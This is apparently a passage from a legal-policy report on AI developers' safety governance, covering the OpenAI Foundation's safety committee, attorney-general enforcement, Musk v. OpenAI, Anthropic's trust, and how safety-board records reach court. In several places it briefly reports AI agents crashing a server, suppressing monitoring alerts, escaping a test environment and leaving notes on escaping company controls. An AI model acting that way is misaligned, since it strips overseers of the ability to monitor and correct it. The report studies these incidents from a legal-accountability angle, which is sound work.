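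OpenAI appears to have met that deadline, which fell in late October 2026, though it was slow to start. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. But when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. That left two Foundation directors, Christiano and Kolter, without a vote on the company's board.

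The Delaware Department of Justice requires at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano clearly counts. But California's memorandum, signed in October 2025, refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the chair. If "current" means someone already on the board when the parties signed, Christiano does not qualify. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which also suggests an existing member. Still, a newcomer who never sat on the company's board is arguably more independent, so California has little reason to object, and it does not appear to have done so.

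### What the committee has done with its powers

Before the Hugging Face break-in, the committee had used its authority at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said it had met no resistance. In a September review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony and called this encouraging, but noted that outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why.

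Much less is public about the committee's work since July. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the break-in. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final say over releases, including the Astra model that OpenAI released in early September, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by then. On September 28 OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that the company attributed the delay to concerns from its researchers. The committee may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI did not say that it had.

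When he joined, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee does not yet give outsiders much that they can verify.

### What the critics say

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. It noted that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious agent activity to the cyber tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, shortly before the break-in.

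Staff at Encode, an advocacy group, and at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which is suing OpenAI, wrote the review. Its facts come largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, but they don't fully support its conclusion. The rule limits what directors may consider, and it was employees who restarted the tests. Showing a breach would require evidence that a director knew about the tests and let them continue to save money or time.

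The complaint about staffing is stronger. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Yet the memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree, so if the committee lacks help, it may be because the Foundation has not insisted on getting it.

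The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on employees to report problems. Korbak and colleagues told the committee that their dismissals in October had made the people they used to work with afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account of the firings, but the committee still has good reason to find out whether employees are afraid to speak.

The coalition also fears that the Foundation's warrant will make the committee favor speed. The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The worry is reasonable, although the Foundation's 26% stake already gives it a large interest in growth, and a nonprofit with no stake would have had little to spend on its mission.

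In May, more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the whole deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### What an attorney general could do about a breach

Bonta could ask the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the memorandum, since both sides agreed to settle disputes there. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent. It sets no penalty for a breach, so the likely remedy is an order to comply, such as one requiring OpenAI to give the safety committee the staff it needs.

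Either attorney general could also use charity law against the Foundation's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that they could step in if the directors kept company board members who were undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Courts can impose remedies on individuals. After New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a jury found in 2024 that its former leader, Wayne LaPierre, owed the group about $4.4 million for misspent funds, and a judge barred him from paid work there for ten years. But the court had earlier refused to let the state seek the group's dissolution.

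LaPierre had spent a charity's money on things like private flights, which is far easier to prove than a bad motive for approving an AI model. Directors who discussed a risk in good faith and misjudged it would have a strong defense. The best evidence against that defense would be a record of the committee discussing how a delay might affect an upcoming share offering.

Third, Bonta could challenge the restructuring itself. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given it accurate information and left out nothing material, and Bonta reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had concealed serious safety problems during the review, he could argue that the agreement no longer holds. A judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had put in many billions of dollars, so this challenge seems more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a lawsuit.

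The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its own special rights. The notice gives the state time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

Bonta's November suit is based on consumer protection and nuisance law, so he does not have to prove why any director acted as they did. He has so far not relied on the agreement in court.

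### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a private donor. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later sued, alleging that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity" by building a business on his donations to a nonprofit. His main claims were breach of charitable trust, arguing that OpenAI had to use his gifts for their intended purpose, and unjust enrichment, arguing that the defendants had wrongly profited from them.

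Musk asked the court to award more than $100 billion to the nonprofit, not to him, and to remove Altman and Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times. He also wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that his donations had no conditions and that he was trying to weaken a competitor of his own company, xAI.

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. On May 18, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Because he sued in August 2024, the cut-off dates for these claims were August 2021 and August 2022, and the cut-off for a third claim was November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).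 Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI argued that someone so close to the company should have known much earlier.

The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. So the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or what a charity that builds a business must keep for the public. The case put testimony about skipped safety reviews on the public record, where other claimants can use it.

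Musk immediately said he would appeal, but he had not filed an appeal by about October, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. His antitrust claims are still pending before the same judge, and a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case ends. On May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal sooner, but the judge had not granted it. She had also sent the entire dispute to mediation. xAI has an appeal against OpenAI before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, but it concerns alleged theft of trade secrets.

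Musk's delay does not prevent California from acting. Its attorney general generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so he could still challenge conduct going back to late 2016. But he approved the restructuring, so he would have to explain what he has learned since.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent and has made no comparable agreement with an attorney general. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power over the board from a special class of shares.

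Anthropic described the trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law when it announced the trust in 2023. A purpose trust exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people, as an ordinary trust does. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose and the interests of those it affects. They owe their duties to that aim, not to the shareholders or any member of the public. They also choose their own successors.

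A director elected by the trustees, such as Vas Narasimhan, owes the same duties as every other director, including the duty to balance, and is not the trustees' agent. If he honestly believes that a launch strikes the right balance, the trustees cannot order him to vote against it.

Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust. But it included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic reasoned that the arrangement was an experiment and might go wrong. Critics objected that it had not disclosed how large the supermajorities were, so outsiders could not tell how secure the trust was.

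The co-founders' special share now also matters because it carries 50.1% of the vote on most questions that the trust does not decide. If it counts in a vote to change the trust, the founders could block any change they disliked. They could not reach a supermajority alone, but would need relatively few other votes to make a change they wanted.

Outsiders probably cannot enforce Anthropic's trust. According to the company's 2023 account, the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both may sometimes prefer a passive trust. Delaware's attorney general could argue that a trust for humanity's benefit is a charity and that she can therefore supervise it, but this argument is difficult because the trustees also have to consider shareholders' profits. No court seems to have ruled on it.

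Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than OpenAI's safety committee, because they have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not sit on its board, but they are also less accountable. If OpenAI's committee ignored a dangerous release, two attorneys general could ask a court to intervene. If Anthropic's trustees did the same, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue the directors over how they balanced shareholders' interests against the company's mission, but would probably have no claim against the trustees for not removing the directors.

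## How a safety board's records reach a court

A safety board's records may be the best evidence of what a developer or its directors knew. Suppose a developer's safety board meets on March 3 to review a new chatbot. A tester reports that the system for detecting suicidal users missed 20% of simulated crises. The board recommends launching on March 20 anyway and improving the detector by the end of June. A company lawyer attends, and the secretary writes two pages of minutes. In May a teenage user kills himself, and in June the developer releases the improved detector.

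The boy's parents sue in California without knowing that the safety board's minutes exist. Before a jury can read the minutes, the parents have to obtain them, defeat any claim of confidentiality, and satisfy the rules of evidence.

### Discovery in an injury case

The parents' lawyers can send the developer a written request for all records of its safety reviews of the chatbot. In California's state courts, the developer normally has 30 days to respond. It cannot withhold the board's minutes merely because they might be inadmissible at trial, since discovery also covers material that could lead to admissible evidence. A judge can narrow an excessive request. European disclosure orders are narrower from the start. The lawyers can also question board members under oath, which helps if the minutes record only that the board "discussed safety".

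A close precedent is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship in Hawaii, hurt his back in 1988 when he slipped, allegedly on oil leaking from mooring equipment. He asked for about a year of minutes from the ship's safety committee. The company handed over heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings, and a jury found that it had not been negligent. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes, reasoning that they might show whether the company knew about the hazard, considered it dangerous and usually fixed such problems quickly. The parents want the March 3 minutes for the same reasons.

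### Subpoenas from attorneys general

An attorney general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI's internal documents on minors' safety and other subjects, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. More subpoenas followed the Hugging Face break-in.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) made 16 requests in August. It covers the OpenAI Foundation and its board members as well as the operating company, so it should reach the Safety and Security Committee's papers. Alabama wants all materials, including drafts, on how OpenAI oversees the safety of its model evaluations. It also wants the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those names would help the state find witnesses, but the request could make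 some employees reluctant to put a concern in writing.

California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. In its November lawsuit, the California Attorney General's Office complained that the company had supplied only a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the state.

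If the state's description is accurate, the state had seen none of the safety committee's minutes when it sued. California's attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena if a company resists it. By suing, Attorney General Bonta also gained access to ordinary discovery.

### A shareholder's books-and-records demand

Shareholders who want to bring a derivative suit need documents before discovery, because they have to show demand futility first. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets them inspect company records for a "proper purpose". Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if the shareholder has some credible evidence of it. The shareholder must make the demand under oath and describe the purpose and the records with reasonable precision. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to the Court of Chancery.

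Until March 2025, shareholders often used books-and-records demands to seek directors' emails. Delaware then limited "books and records" to a list of mainly formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings and materials directors received in connection with their decisions. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that the list does not include informal email. A judge can order the company to produce other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are essential.

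The first Boeing case might have gone differently under these rules, because some of the evidence of bad faith came from a director's emails. But a board cannot protect itself by keeping no minutes, since the court can then order the company to produce their "functional equivalent", which might well be emails.

A shareholder's access also depends on which safety board wrote the document. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of directors, so its minutes are on the list. Papers from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and reports by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are on it only if the directors received them in connection with a decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most power over safety, but it belongs to the Foundation. The Foundation is not a subsidiary of the operating company, so the company's shareholders may have no right to inspect the committee's minutes.

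The company can also insist that everything it hands over counts as part of any later complaint. A judge can then check whether the shareholder has quoted an alarming sentence out of context. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn read the safety committee's reports alongside the complaint. One report, for example, described debris left inside planes but also listed better tools and stricter inspections.

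### The 2025 order in the Boeing case

The pension funds in that case had asked for board papers and for copies of the millions of pages Boeing had already given to the plaintiffs in a related federal suit in Virginia. They argued that copying would be no real burden and that they would get the documents eventually. Boeing's directors and officers objected that the judge had not yet decided whether the complaint could proceed.

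Zurn sided with the defendants on June 26, 2025, according to Speers and Wu's *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility*. The funds had already used Section 220 and found enough to file a complaint. Shareholders generally cannot use discovery to show demand futility, because the law presumes that the board can handle the corporation's claims. She said the fact "a rule is easy to break does not justify breaking it". It also made sense to wait while the defendants were asking her to dismiss the whole case.

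The federal case in Virginia moved much faster. In May 2025 the judge ordered Boeing to share disclosures about falsely certified work and some directors to testify under oath, according to Law360's *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension and Retirement System v. Calhoun et al* (2025). BFA, a law firm representing some of the funds, says the parties have since completed discovery. Suing over a company's safety statements can therefore produce documents that never come out in a suit over its directors' oversight of safety.

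Zurn's rule spares companies expensive record searches over weak claims. But because of it, shareholders must usually rely on papers that the directors received or approved to prove what the directors knew.

### Leaks, evaluators and published reports

Some records leak before anyone demands them, and lawyers can learn from a leak what to ask for, even if it is not admissible in court. Reuters reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues quoted the report in a letter to Sam Altman. Alabama then demanded every record about the notes.

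Whistleblower laws protect some employees who take documents or concerns to the authorities. A party to a lawsuit can also subpoena the test results and correspondence that outside evaluators keep. A developer that shares its lawyers' advice with an evaluator may lose the right to keep that advice confidential.

Developers disclose a good deal themselves. OpenAI promised to publish its findings on the break-in and share a technical report with the authorities, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. California's complaint then cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The state would probably have asked for the same information in discovery even if OpenAI had not disclosed it, and publishing first at least let OpenAI explain it.

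### What a developer can withhold

In the chatbot case, the developer will probably argue that the March 3 minutes are privileged because a lawyer attended. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so the tester would still have to say under oath how many crises the detector missed.

When a meeting has both legal and business purposes, federal courts in California ask which purpose was primary. The state's own courts apply a similar test. The board met on March 3 to decide whether the chatbot was ready, which is a business question even with a lawyer present. If the lawyer warned that a launch could lead to lawsuits, the developer could black out that passage but would have to hand over the rest. It would also have to provide a privilege log giving the date, author and recipients of anything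 it withheld and the reason for withholding it, so the parents would at least learn that the advice existed.

The Ninth Circuit's *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025) gives developers more room to keep reviews of an accident privileged. In the San Diego sheriff's department, a board of four commanders and the chief legal adviser reviewed deaths in jail and other serious incidents. According to the department's manual, the board's purpose was to consult lawyers about incidents that might lead to lawsuits. Two of the three judges held that its reports were privileged in full, although the board also recommended changes to training and policy. Judge Lucy Koh dissented, noting that some reports did not record a lawyer speaking or even attending. She would have protected only the privileged passages. The two judges in the majority later voted against rehearing the case.

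A developer could set up a similar board to review incidents, but it would have to be candid about the board's purpose. California's state auditor had criticized the sheriff's board for apparently putting protection from lawsuits ahead of inmates' welfare, and the court cited this criticism as evidence that the reports were privileged. A developer that tells the public its safety board exists to protect people would struggle to convince a judge that the board exists mainly to get legal advice. It also generally cannot cite the board's review to a jury as evidence of its care while refusing to produce the review.

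A separate rule, work product protection, covers material prepared by or for a lawyer because of expected litigation. Courts consider the main reason for creating a document and whether the company routinely creates such documents, according to the National Law Review. The March 3 minutes would fail this test. An investigation that the developer's lawyers ordered after the parents threatened to sue would be more likely to qualify, but hiring lawyers to run it is not always enough. In 2020 a federal judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

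Trade secrets rarely justify withholding a document completely. The judge can issue a protective order that lets only the parents' lawyers and experts see details such as how the detector works. Such an order may not keep the document secret forever. After Frankie Greer, the injured inmate, settled his case against San Diego County, news organizations persuaded the trial judge to unseal the board's reports. The county blocked the unsealing on appeal only because the reports were privileged.

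### Should candid safety reviews be confidential?

The cruise company in *Dowling* argued for a broader privilege covering "self-critical analysis", on the grounds that people will write less frankly about dangers if an opponent may read their words in court. The judges refused to apply this privilege to routine reviews done before an accident, reasoning that companies already have strong reasons to carry them out, including avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputations. Carmakers had kept testing their cars even after Ford's cost calculations led to punitive damages in the Pinto case.

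The court was more sympathetic to investigations after an accident, but it did not create a privilege for them. Neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Supreme Court recognizes one, according to *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc. et al*, a later case about a shipping company's accident report. Under California state law, only the legislature can create new privileges, so an appeals court refused to recognize one for self-critical analysis in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

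Legislatures have protected some hospital safety records from disclosure. California shields the records of hospital committees that review the quality of care. A 2005 federal law keeps confidential the analyses of mistakes that hospitals send to approved outside organizations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. The law does not cover patients' medical records or information that a hospital keeps for other purposes. But Florida's voters gave patients access to records of medical errors in 2004, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the federal law did not override that right.

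A similar law for AI could encourage developers to share near misses, such as an agent that briefly escaped its test environment. Other developers could then fix the same weakness before it hurt anyone. Board members might also write more bluntly if they did not expect a plaintiff's lawyer to quote them in court.

But confidentiality would hurt the families of chatbot users more than it hurts patients. A patient still has the medical record, which often shows what the doctors did. A family may have the chat logs, but the developer has the test results and the records of why it launched the product. The judges in *Dowling* also warned that a privilege for product safety reviews would make it nearly impossible to prove the kind of malice that justifies punitive damages.

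A narrow law seems reasonable. It could protect analyses that developers prepare for an independent safety organization, but not test results, launch decisions or reports to directors. Under such a law, the parents would still get the March 3 minutes.

### Getting the minutes into evidence

Once the parents have the minutes, the developer may object that they are hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The hearsay rule has an exception for an opponent's own statements, which in federal court covers what employees say about their work while they still have the job. California's exception generally covers only statements by people with authority to speak for the company, so it might cover the head of safety but not a junior tester.

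The parents can also present the minutes as a business record if the company routinely writes minutes soon after its meetings and a witness explains how it does so. That would help show what the tester told the board. To prove that the detector missed 20% of crises, the parents may need the test data or the tester's testimony. But the hearsay rule does not apply if they want to show only that the board received a warning, because the warning matters whether or not the figure was right.

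The judge can still exclude a passage that would inflame the jury more than inform it, such as a tasteless joke about the test.

### Can the parents mention the later fix?

The June update suggests that a better detector was possible in March, but Federal Rule 407 bars the parents from using a fix made after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from making their products safer. The parents could still use the fix for another purpose, such as showing that it was feasible if the developer denied that it was.

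California bars evidence of later fixes when it is offered to prove negligence, but not in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when a vehicle fell into a canyon blamed its aluminum gearbox. After the accident, the manufacturer switched to a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change, reasoning that a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one case.

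The choice of court can therefore matter a great deal. Jurors in the state case over Suzanne Adams's killing could hear about later changes to ChatGPT as evidence of a design defect, while jurors in the federal case over her son's suicide probably could not. But *Ault* would not help her estate if California's courts decide that ChatGPT is not a product.

Both rules cover only fixes made after the injury. If the developer had released the better detector in April and the boy had died in May while using an older version, the rules would not stop his parents from citing the update. The rules also generally don't cover an investigation into what went wrong. A federal appeals court, in *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989), distinguished a report on a crash from the safety measures that might follow it.

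Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If OpenAI argued in court that better isolation was impractical in July, California could cite these promises in reply.

### The duty to keep records

A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually send a "litigation hold", an instruction to keep the records and switch off automatic deletion. In their August letter, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its internal reviews, safety complaints and recommendations for extra safeguards, and warned of sanctions if it did not. Alabama also wants to know who destroyed any missing document, when, how and why.

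In federal court, the penalty for losing electronic records depends largely on intent. If a company lost records through carelessness and the loss hurt the other side's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against it. California judges can also fine a company or tell jurors that they may hold the destruction against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

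Informal messages are especially easy to lose. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in litigation over its app store. He let jurors infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and they found against the company. A safety board that debates a launch in disappearing messages and keeps only minutes could expose its company to the same inference.

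A developer can normally delete old records under a routine policy if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit. OpenAI has less freedom to do this because it already faces dozens of suits over ChatGPT and can expect more. Keeping everything would raise privacy problems, though, because the records include users' private conversations. In 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, for use in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to users. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

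## What a safety board's conduct proves

What a safety board's records prove in court depends mostly on what the board knew before the harm and what the company did with its advice.

In the earlier example, a developer's testers find just before a launch that a new chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm. A four-week delay would cost $30 million and prevent an expected $60 million of injuries, so launching on time is negligent under the Hand formula if the company knows or should know those figures. The developer launches on time anyway, and a user kills himself. His family sues the company, and a shareholder sues the directors.

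### Four versions of the same launch

Suppose a company's safety board is a committee of directors that can recommend a delay but cannot order one, and the chief executive decides. The company states on its website that the board reviews every model before release.

| What the facts prove about | No safety board | Nobody tells the board | The board advises delay and the chief executive overrules it | The board approves and records its reasons |
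|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The testers knew, which usually counts as the company knowing | The testers knew, and perhaps whoever held back their report | The directors on the board and the chief executive knew | The directors on the board knew |
| A feasible safer design | The family needs the testers' files or an expert | The family needs the testers' files or an expert | Strong evidence that a fix was available | Evidence that a fix was available, and of why the board rejected it |
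| Reasonable care | Little evidence of a careful process | The company broke its own procedure | Strong evidence of carelessness, unless the chief executive had a good reason | The company's best evidence of care, if the reasons hold up |
| Deception | None, unless the company claimed to have a review | The website was wrong | The website was literally true but could mislead | The website was accurate |
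| Directors' good faith | In doubt if nobody reported to them on safety | Usually intact | Intact if they took the warning seriously | Strong evidence of good faith |

A company without a safety board cannot defend itself by saying that its directors never heard of the danger, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's own knowledge. But lacking a board does not prove carelessness. A small developer whose chief engineer reads every test result and can postpone a launch may be safer than a large one with a committee. The directors are more exposed than the company, because shareholders can bring the kind of claim that Blue Bell's directors faced over contaminated ice cream.

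If a safety board never receives a report, the reason matters. A tester who forgot to send it was careless, but an executive who held it back until after the launch probably expected the board to object. A jury may find that worse than overruling the board openly. The company's directors will usually avoid liability, since a warning that never reached them is not a red flag. They would be at greater risk if they knew that managers were holding back reports and did nothing.

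When a company overrules its safety board, the board's advice becomes the family's strongest evidence. In *USA Trends and Developments* (2026), Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, who defend companies in such cases, imagine a trial over an AI app that shipped with its safety features switched off because those features put off new users. They write that the most dangerous sentence the jury could hear is "They didn't have to design it this way." In the chatbot case, the company's own directors would have written something close to that before anyone died. The chief executive could still weaken this evidence by showing that the board had asked for more time before nine of the last ten launches.

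If the board approved the launch, the case depends on its reasons. Suppose the engineers had estimated that the fix would prevent only a quarter of the injuries, worth $20 million. Launching on time would then have been reasonable, even if the true figure was three-quarters. Reasons written down after the death will carry much less weight.

### Testimony that OpenAI skipped reviews

The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced evidence that people had bypassed a safety board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. She said Microsoft had offered a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

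Campbell said the released model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents and follow its safety processes reliably as the technology grew more powerful. Under cross-examination, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

That answer helped against Musk, but it would help less against an injured user. A jury in a negligence case compares OpenAI with a reasonable developer, and xAI may not meet that standard. The absence of harm from the India release matters more, because it rules out a negligence claim over that release. In a suit over a later release, judges generally would not let a plaintiff use the earlier lapse to argue that OpenAI was careless again. The plaintiff could still use it to show that OpenAI's leaders knew people could bypass the review, especially if someone bypassed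 it again and a user got hurt.

OpenAI's nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept its main board informed. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had expressed extreme concern that the company released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so a jury might discount her account.

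Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most damaging testimony. She said chief executive Sam Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). A jury that believed her could conclude that Altman himself had kept a model from the board.

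Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about assumed facts, so his testimony does not help prove that those facts are true.

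The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so no court has ruled on whether any of this testimony is accurate. Other plaintiffs could call the same witnesses. If a witness were unavailable, they could probably use the transcript of her testimony against OpenAI, because the company had the chance to question her.

### One minute in two lawsuits

The same document can hurt the company and protect its directors. Suppose the safety board in the chatbot example approved the launch, and its minutes include this entry:

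> Testers reported that the chatbot sometimes encouraged self-harm. Engineers expected a four-week fix to prevent a quarter of injuries, while the lead tester expected it to prevent three-quarters. The committee asked why the estimates differed, approved the launch, and requested monthly injury figures.

The family's lawyer would read this to the jury because it proves that the company knew of the danger and had a fix available. It also shows that the person who knew the tests best gave an estimate that made launching unreasonable. The company would have to explain why it preferred the engineers' figure.

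In the shareholder's suit, the directors' lawyer would quote the entry in their defense. It shows that they received a warning, asked a sensible question about it and arranged to hear more. They may have chosen the wrong estimate, but that is not bad faith. Boeing's directors won in 2026 with records of this kind.

The results are consistent because the two lawsuits require proof of different things. The family must show that the company took too little care, while the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The company could therefore pay the family $5 million and recover none of it from the directors.

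The entry would help the directors less if the monthly figures never arrived and nobody asked for them. The shareholder could then argue that the directors had set up a reporting system and consciously ignored it.

### Punitive damages

A board's knowledge can also determine whether the company pays punitive damages in addition to compensation. In California, section 3294 of the Civil Code requires the plaintiff to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct that shows a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety, so a company can act with malice without wanting to hurt anyone. It is not enough to prove that the company was careless or should have known about the danger.

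A corporation can be liable for punitive damages over an employee's malicious act only if an officer, director or "managing agent" committed the act, authorized it, approved it afterward, or knew that the employee was unfit and kept him on in conscious disregard of others' safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy, so being a supervisor is not enough to qualify.

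In the chatbot example, the testers probably do not qualify. If nobody told the safety board, the family has to find someone else senior to the testers who knew of the danger. If the chief executive read the board's advice and launched anyway to beat a competitor, the family can show that an officer knew of a serious danger, and has a written record of when. If he and the board honestly believed that the fix would do little good, that belief is a strong defense even if a jury finds it careless.

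What counts against the company also depends on the type of safety board. Most members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also sit on the operating company's board, so what they knew and approved could count against the company as well as the Foundation. Members of the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and a court might not consider them managing agents. But their reports go to the chief executive, who is an officer, or to his designee. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are neither officers nor directors, so a warning that reached only them would probably not be enough to count against the company.

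Punitive damages can exceed the cost of the precaution. The Supreme Court's guideline could allow nine times the compensation, so a $5 million verdict for one family could bring another $45 million in punitive damages, more than the $30 million cost of the delay. California also does not let companies insure against punitive damages.

Relatives cannot recover punitive damages for their own loss when someone dies. To seek those damages, they have to bring a separate claim for the estate, over what the person suffered before death. In a suicide case, the estate might rely on the psychological harm that a chatbot allegedly caused in the preceding weeks.

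### What Ford's managers knew about the Pinto

The best-known example of a company punished for what its managers knew is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), decided by the California Court of Appeal. In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw.

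Ford had crash-tested the design before selling it. In a test at 21 miles per hour, parts of the rear axle assembly punctured the fuel tank. Modified cars did better in other tests. For $15.30 per car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray's. That car was going between 28 and 37 miles per hour.

The test results went up the chain of command to the vice presidents who approved production. In April 1971 one of them chaired a product review meeting where participants discussed an engineers' report on Ford's fuel tanks. The report recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add a protective layer to the affected cars. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

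Ford's meeting resembled the version of the chatbot case in which the safety board approves the launch and records its reasons. Senior people received the results, discussed a fix and postponed it. This process did not protect Ford, because the recorded reason for the delay was to save money and the fixes were cheap.

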